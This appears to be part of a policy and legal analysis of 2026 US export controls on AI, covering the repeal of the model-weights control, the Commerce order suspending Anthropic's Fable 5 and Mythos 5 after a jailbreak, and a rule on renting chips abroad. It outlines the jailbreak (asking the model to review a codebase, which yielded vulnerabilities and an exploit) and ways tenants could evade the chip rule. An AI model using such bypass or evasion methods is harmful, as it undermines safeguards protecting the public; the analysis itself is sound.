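BIS repealed the control in its interim final rule of 19 November 2026, most of which concerns remote access to advanced chips. The rule removed ECCN 4E091 and its licence requirement. Gayed lists the related deletions: the foreign direct product rule for weights, red flag 28, the EAR's definition of "model weights", the licence exception for the 18 partner countries and American companies, and the scheme for validated data centres. Removing the exception also ended the rate limits, guards and background checks that BIS had required of people who held weights under it.

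BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, both about chips. One is a licence exception for certain shipments of advanced chips for manufacturing, and the other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The new control on data centres depends on that worldwide scope because most advanced chips are made outside the United States.

In its summary of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no separate reason for dropping the weights control. It noted that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and described the repeal as formalising the decision of May 2025. In its press release, BIS (2026) explained only the remote-access provisions. The only stated reasons are therefore the general complaints of 2025 about innovation, paperwork and diplomacy. The lack of enforcement explains why removing the control would disrupt few companies, but not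 why the government no longer wanted one.

One possible explanation is that the administration considers computing power the better thing to control. In the new rule, BIS said it wanted to restrict chips that could be used to run advanced models as well as to train them. A foreign company with a stolen copy of a large model still needs chips to run it, and chips are easier to count than files. This explanation is an inference. Chip controls also do less against a thief that already has enough chips, and running a model for a small number of users takes far less computing power than training it did.

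As of December 2026, the United States has no general licence requirement for model weights, open or closed. A developer can usually send a copy of its best closed model to a cloud company in India, Brazil or the Gulf without asking BIS. It no longer has to work out whether a foreign contractor in its San Francisco office needs a licence under 4E091 to handle the weights. Foreign use of a hosted model is even less restricted. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

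Closed weights are now generally EAR99 items again, still subject to end-use and end-user controls and to restrictions on the most heavily embargoed destinations. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes another limit, which BIS set out on the day it stopped enforcing the rule. Americans may need a licence to help train a model for a company headquartered in China if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

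BIS can also bring a general control back quickly by issuing an interim final rule without first asking for public comment, as it did when it created 4E091. The government can restrict a particular company's models without a general control, as it did in June 2026 with its order on two of Anthropic's models.

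## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later. The US government had never used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Several lawyers who analysed the order doubted that export law allowed this.

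### Four days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too.

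On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way past these safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects the press reports of what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. On one call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that this was a bad decision.

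The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that night and left its other models running.

### What Lutnick ordered

The order was an is-informed letter to Amodei, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce did not publish it, but reporters obtained copies. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter's central requirement, that Anthropic obtain an individual licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

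Lutnick included deemed exports, so the requirement applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own staff. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so an engineer with a green card could have kept using Fable while a colleague on a work visa could not. Lutnick set no end date and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

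Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The two accounts are compatible because Lutnick named a legal ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but not the facts behind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the fullest legal analysis of the order, notes that the letter does not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

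### Why the government acted

Anthropic and the administration's defenders agree that the order's immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, but not on how serious it was.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic later gave more detail: Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

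David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the other side in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that, after talking to people inside and outside government, he believed the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials had then reluctantly issued the order. He considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition, and said Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

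Anthropic's account is better documented, and if its tests are right, this jailbreak gave an attacker very little. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and officials could reasonably worry less about these particular bugs than about what else a user might get from Fable with the same method. Officials have not published an assessment that would settle this. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their opinion accurately, it is hard to reconcile with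 an emergency.

Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, while Sacks denied that it was connected to the dispute.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a different explanation. One unnamed source said that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in conversations about the order.

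The government did not cite theft or distillation as a concern. Lutnick's stated fear was that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and neither Sacks nor Kessler spoke of stolen weights or copied capabilities. Albergotti mentions distillation only as something China might attempt if it had access. The order would have kept foreign companies from distilling Fable unless they hid their nationality, but only because it kept out all foreign users.

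### How Anthropic regained access

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Four days later two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) published. The members asked what facts the order was based on, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

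Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. The annex named more than 100 organisations, all American, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

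The letter also allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, they still needed a licence to use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to actively look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research.

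Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and an older model, Opus 4.8, now answers those requests for Fable's users. Anthropic began restoring Fable to the public on 1 July.

Anthropic no longer needs a licence for either model, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic had offered some of this cooperation before June, but it now risks another shutdown if it stops cooperating.

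### The authority behind the letter

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets Commerce issue is-informed letters where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence user or use. Like other end-use controls, it applies whether or not an item is on the control list. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

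Both provisions partly support the government. The statute's examples of interim controls include informing a person that a licence is required. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services.

The order's breadth is difficult to justify. Section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to restrict Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. Commerce could answer that diversion normally involves an intermediary, since a Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to open an account in their own name and might well use one in Toronto. However, the officer could just as easily use an American's account, which the order did not restrict.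 The same reasoning would also justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything a spy might want.

Procedure was another weak point. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that none is needed for is-informed letters. That answer is reasonable for section 744.22 but less convincing for the emerging-technology power, because the notice process applies to that power.

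Commerce also had to show that a model is an "item". The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified what Fable was required for. The weights are the part of a model that is easiest to classify as technology, and BIS had classified them that way in ECCN 4E091. But that control had exempted API users and the permanent staff of American companies, both of whom Lutnick restricted.

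The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have avoided the order under the EAR's exclusion for published software. This seems doubtful, since Anthropic had let the public use Fable but had never released the model itself.

### Whether a query is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable to repair a program, the prompt goes to a server and the model's answer comes back. The weights, architecture and source code stay on the server. To require a licence for this exchange, Commerce has to show that something under its export controls went to Toronto.

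BIS had long held that remote use of software is not an export, which counts against this. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June and which cloud companies had widely relied on. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that power.

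The exchange is hard to classify as a "release" of the model. A release has to reveal the technology, and BIS explained when it revised its definitions in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not enough. A Fable user sees the model's answers but learns very little about how it works.

The government's best argument is that Fable's answers may themselves be technology under export-control law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reasons that an answer may qualify if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. If Fable sends working attack code to Toronto, that code has crossed the border, wherever the weights are. Officials cannot read each answer beforehand, so if they believed that Fable's safeguards no longer held, they could argue that only a general ban would keep such answers from going abroad. Loveless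 (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the practical case for stopping the transfers first and arguing about the technical merits later.

This argument depends on whether the safeguards worked, which is disputed. It also fits the letter badly, because Lutnick required a licence for the models rather than for a class of dangerous answers, and most of what foreigners got from Fable had nothing to do with cyberattacks. An order limited to controlled cyber information would have been much easier to defend.

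Commerce could instead have argued that distillation can make large-scale access to a model worth nearly as much as a copy of it. The Harvard Law Review essay answers this argument with an analogy to software. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay reasons that a chat with Fable should likewise not count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible.

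The analogy applies only to users inside the United States, because emailing object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, the simpler argument is that one person's questions are not enough to reproduce a model. A government worried about distillation would restrict customers who send millions of queries rather than all foreign nationals. Under the rules in force in June, ordinary use of a hosted model was probably not an export, although some individual answers could have been.

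### Foreigners inside the United States

The deemed-export rule fits some of Anthropic's staff reasonably well. An engineer who works directly with the weights has access to what makes the model valuable, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that this access is probably a release of technology. Anthropic could still have argued that weights are more like object code than technology.

A restriction on staff also has drawbacks. Rozenshtein warned that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak and would, over time, make it very hard for American companies to recruit abroad. In Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), a podcast interview, the former White House and State Department official Chris McGuire said that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export controls because of concerns about American business.

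The deemed-export rule fits customers much less well. A French student in Boston who asks Fable for help with an essay sees no weights or source code. To treat that as an export to France, Commerce would have to apply the rule and also rely on a doubtful definition of "release."

### What Anthropic could have done

Anthropic could have applied for a licence, as Lutnick instructed in his letter. BIS has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. A licence might have worked for a few hundred named engineers, but would have been unlikely to work for a consumer product with customers worldwide. Under the EAR, a company could also appeal an administrative action to the under secretary who runs BIS, but Anthropic would have been asking Kessler, who held that post, to overrule his superior, Lutnick.

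Anthropic could have sued, but the case would have been harder than an ordinary challenge to a federal agency. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from the statute that normally lets courts review agencies for arbitrary decisions or skipped procedures. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act or violated the Constitution. The doubts about whether a query is an export would have supported the first argument.

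On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington to have the order vacated. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other law. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the president may not restrict under IEEPA. This argument was weaker because Lutnick had relied on a different statute, which has no such limit. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the court no longer had an order to vacate.

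Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and both models were available again in under three weeks. Negotiating was almost certainly faster than litigation, but it left the legal questions unresolved.

### One letter and a ban by nationality

Lutnick did not need a published rule, public comment or agreement from other departments to take a model off the market. Mayer Brown notes that any company selling AI-driven cloud products could face the same treatment if BIS extends its reasoning. On 26 June, OpenAI released new models to a small group of partners first, which the government had requested without sending a letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June.

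Critics objected to this discretion more than to the idea of regulating dangerous models. Days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, with protections against arbitrary decisions. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could make developers less open with the government about their models. Several European politicians took the order as proof that they could not rely on American AI, and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that somebody else can unplug.

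Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint, and the company stopped all use of both models within hours. Lutnick could not have stopped people from using an open-weight model this way, because they would already have had copies. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, but this is mostly wrong for hosted models.

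Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, because an email address and a payment card do not show citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French student in Boston, and thousands of people may use a single business customer's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

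Lutnick may have intended to cut off Americans' access to Fable as well as foreigners'. According to a reporter's post preserved by Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick on the Friday that the ban meant Anthropic could not offer the model at all, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." Export law gives Commerce no direct power to stop an American in the United States from using an American model, but the ban on foreigners had that effect because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

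## The November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips abroad

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent the Nvidia chips they were not able to buy, including the best ones. Exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to China and, since 2023, to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere else. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips, install them in Johor and let a Chinese company use them over the internet. BIS closed much of this gap with its interim final rule of 19 November, which also removed the control on model weights.

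### Why renting was legal

The gap came from BIS's interpretation of the law. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. This interpretation suited a law about goods, since a customer who rents a chip never possesses it and cannot resell it or build it into a missile. From October 2022, however, the government was trying to keep computing power itself from Chinese companies, which could still get it by renting.

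One argument for leaving chip rental unrestricted is that a data centre operator can cut off a tenant, and BIS can cut off the operator's supply of chips, whereas BIS cannot control chips already smuggled into China. The rent also goes to companies that buy American hardware instead of Huawei's. The weakness of this argument is that tenants keep the models they train, and nobody can disable those models after the rental ends.

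### Two earlier attempts

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify each foreign customer's identity, record details such as the customer's address, source of payment and internet addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Commerce could then have ordered providers to restrict accounts held by particular customers or from particular countries.

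The proposal was mainly meant to gather information. It applied to American providers and their resellers, so a Malaysian company that owned its chips and found its own customers would have had no duties under it. Commerce had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement to report AI training. The customer checks rested partly on an older order that Trump had signed at the end of his first term, but Commerce does not appear to have taken them any further.

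The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Mike Lawler, would change the statute instead. It would add remote access, meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, to the activities BIS can license. The House passed one version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed another on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate does not appear to have voted on this version, which will also lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

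BIS went ahead without the new power by using an end-use control on the physical chip. The control does not seem to apply when a Chinese company rents chips located in the United States, because those chips are never exported. The 2024 proposal would have covered such rentals, and the bill would probably let BIS control them.

### The licence requirement

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give certain companies "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. The control covers advanced AI chips, servers containing them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory,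 the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as a separate item, according to Morrison Foerster.

In a hypothetical example, a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. It rents 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of an AI company in Hangzhou, and the rest to Malaysian banks and universities. The subsidiary counts as a Chinese customer because its ultimate parent is in China. It would probably still count if it rented through a Thai reseller, because the control covers indirect access.

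Whether a contract needs a licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on where the data centre is. A contract that needs a licence would still need one if the data centre were in Paris or Dubai. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the rule as a control on data centres in embargoed countries.

The control also depends on what the data centre does as a whole. If the Johor site gives the Hangzhou company more than the permitted amount of computing power, a supplier that knows this must have a licence to send any more covered chips there, even if they are for the banks. This is presumably one reason Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

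BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly. It reviews licence applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so the Johor operator may be able to keep its tenant.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is probably welcome to Chinese companies with large shopping and video apps abroad, but its limits are hard to enforce. A tenant can use the same chips to rank videos and later to train a language model, and an operator that respects its tenants' privacy may not notice the change.

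### Twelve million units of TPP

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the figure that BIS uses to measure a chip's computing power. For one chip,

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length makes up for this. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its highest score counts.

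Manufacturers' advertised speeds usually count both operations already, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. BIS ignores the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Without that, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. Its successor, Rubin, has a TPP of about 140,000, based on the 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second that Nvidia announced for training.

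| Chip | TPP | Most chips that stay within 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | about 85 |

The Hangzhou company's 500 B200s come to 18,000,000, which is 50% above the threshold. The operator could avoid the licence requirement by renting the company only 333 chips.

The threshold is low by the standards of the largest AI companies. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times as many as the control allows. But 757 chips are enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model on which R1 is based, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. On 757 H800s, the same training would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. If better methods cut the computation needed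 by a factor of three each year, a company could train an equally good model a year from now in under two months with the same number of chips.

An operator with several Chinese tenants also has to know whether to add their computing power together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing supplied to "companies" in one place and to "an entity" in another. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 300 B200s each would exceed the 12,000,000 threshold together but not separately. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power among the main issues for industry to raise in comments.

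### Splitting, swapping and repackaging

An operator could avoid a threshold set for each data centre by splitting a tenant's chips between two sites, so BIS counts "linked data centers" as one. These are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Johor operator moved 250 of the tenant's chips to a second building in Kuala Lumpur, each site would supply only 9,000,000, but the total would still be 18,000,000 if the two sites were linked in this way.

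A tenant could instead rent 300 B200s from each of five unrelated operators. Those sites would not ordinarily share workloads, so each would seem to stay under the threshold, unless BIS treated the tenant's own software as linking them. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly during training and long-distance connections are slow. It would work much better for running a finished model or trying out many small ones.

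The rule also covers changes of use after the chips arrive. Under the EAR, a transfer within a foreign country includes a change in an item's end use or end user, even if the item stays where it is. Suppose the Hangzhou company had started with 300 chips, which needs no licence, and wanted to take over 200 more when a bank stopped renting them. The operator would need a licence before handing over the 200. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale.

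The usual de minimis allowance for foreign-made products with little American content does not apply either. A covered American chip remains subject to section 744.24 even after a manufacturer in Taiwan, for example, builds it into a larger system. Otherwise companies could escape the control by selling the chips inside expensive foreign equipment.

### Ninety days for existing tenants

Operators already supplying more than the threshold when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so, or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is tight because BIS can take the full 90 days to process an application. It also has to process applications from the countries that now need licences for ordinary purchases.

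Unusually, the penalty BIS is threatening is to withhold future chips. That is a stronger threat than a fine for a data centre that has to replace and expand its hardware every few years, but a weaker one for an operator with no plans to buy more Nvidia chips. Such an operator could keep its Chinese tenant until its existing chips wore out, although it would be taking a legal risk.

### Five more countries

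BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries it considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips, so the Johor operator needs a licence to buy more B200s even if every tenant is a Malaysian university. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

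Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are due monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Johor without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor there would have to apply for one. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage that has little to do with where chips go missing, though BIS can punish an American company more easily. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so Microsoft would still need a licence to supply a large volume of computing to a Chinese tenant in Johor.

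In 2025 BIS complained that the AI Diffusion Rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. BIS has now done something similar to five countries, although without quotas. The choice is easier to defend for Southeast Asia, where operators have built many data centres close to Chinese customers, than for Brazil.

The rule also makes it harder for companies in the restricted countries to have their own AI chips made. A factory must presume that any advanced processor it makes is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS removed some of the ways to overcome this presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence for such chips.

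### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

The rule had been in preparation for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, citing two people familiar with the process, reports that the rule could help the department answer its critics. By mid-November the department was facing a good deal of criticism, mostly about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore.

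American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that a former executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to Stan, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive shortly before BIS released the rule, after admitting to an affair with this former executive. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reports an allegation that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. By 25 November, when the story ran, Nvidia had reinstated Huang, and lawmakers and state officials were asking whether the company had skirted export rules.

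Nobody has proved these allegations. Megaspeed told the press that the executive left in August 2025, that it had begun an internal investigation, and that the reports about its business were "not supported by verifiable evidence" (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe*, 2026). Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Neither department had announced charges by 1 December.

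Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Sending restricted chips on to China without a licence was already illegal, so section 744.24 adds little against the conduct that officials suspect. The licence requirement for Singapore and its neighbours is more relevant, because BIS can now examine a buyer there before the chips leave the factory.

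BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS's statement suggests that the agency may not have chosen the details of a rule it will have to interpret and enforce. The statement does not affect the rule's legal force, since BIS issued the rule under its own authority.

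### Was some of the renting already illegal?

Morrison Foerster writes that, in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS is right that some of these arrangements already needed a licence, the data centres' operators and suppliers could face new paperwork and penalties for past conduct.

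BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", saying that a licence was already necessary to supply advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The scope of that earlier requirement depends on what "for" means. On a narrow reading, it covered only chips delivered to such a company or its subsidiary. On a broader reading, a Malaysian company might have needed a licence to buy 5,000 chips for a building designed around one Chinese tenant, with a contract already signed.

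The broader reading is hard to reconcile with the advice BIS gave in 2009 and 2014, which the industry relied on, though it has some appeal where the operator is the buyer in little more than name. According to Wiley, American export controls before this rule did not bar data centres from providing remote access to places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence. A court would also ask why BIS needed section 744.24 if the older rule already covered most of this. The government would have a much better case against an operator that hid its tenant's identity, because the concealment suggests that the operator thought something was wrong.

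### Enforcing the rule

Customs officers can sometimes find smuggled chips, but prohibited tenants are harder to detect because the chips they rent are where the paperwork says they are. The Hangzhou company could rent through a new company in Dubai with a local director and no visible Chinese owner. If the operator made reasonable enquiries and found nothing, it would not have the knowledge that the control requires, and its supplier would know even less.

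Tracking the chips' location would do little about this. According to Bot Mutiny, Representative Bill Foster has said that Nvidia privately told him it could implement chip tracking. Tracking might show that a server moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but it would not show who was logged in to a server that stayed in Singapore.

BIS does have some advantages. Hundreds of modern chips cost millions of dollars, use a noticeable amount of electricity and leave a record of bills, so a large tenant is less anonymous than someone with a chatbot account. The operator usually knows more about the tenant than it reports to the authorities. Operators also depend on Nvidia for their next chips. These pressures should work fairly well on large companies with reputations to protect and less well on companies set up to serve a single customer.

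BIS will need help from foreign governments with the second kind. It has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system, and it has threatened to put companies on the Entity List. Threats alone may not produce much cooperation. In September 2025, Singapore asked for American help with its own Megaspeed inquiry, and it says it received "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report in Public Trust Tracker's timeline.

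China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports. The control took effect two days later. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may then change the threshold or how it treats linked sites.

### Why it matters for distillation

A company distilling an American model through its API at first has only a large collection of text. It still needs chips to train a model on that text, and the new control can make those chips harder to get. The control's effect depends on which stage of the work the company is doing.

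The distilled answers themselves need surprisingly little computing power. In the earlier example, ten million answers came to 10 billion tokens. To train a model the size of V3, with 37 billion parameters in use for each token, on all of them once takes

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^10 ≈ 2.2 × 10^21

operations. If 757 H100s work at 40 percent of their peak speed, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and finish in about two hours. Even if the company went through the data several times, much less efficiently, it would need only a few days on chips that it could rent without a licence. It could also use chips it already has in China.

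Training the underlying model, V3, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, 1,500 times as many as this round of distillation. A company can skip this stage by downloading someone else's open-weight model, but to compete with the best American models it will probably have to train a bigger one of its own. It may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at each problem and learns from the ones that succeed, and this can take a lot of computing power too. It also needs chips to run the model for customers. The control on renting makes all these stages harder.

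The control probably does not reach the act of distillation, even if a Chinese customer who queries an American model hosted in Brazil could be said to have "indirect access" to the chips there. Generating those 10 billion tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^22 operations, or less than a day's work for 757 H100s at the same efficiency. Spread over a month, this is under 3 percent of what the threshold allows, and it would stay well below the threshold even if generating text were several times less efficient than training. In its introduction to the rule, BIS lists "algorithmic theft" among the dangers, but as something that an adversary's advanced model could assist with, alongside cyber-espionage and disinformation. A company with enough chips can still collect the answers if the American developer lets it open an account.

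## The US case that Chinese companies distilled American models

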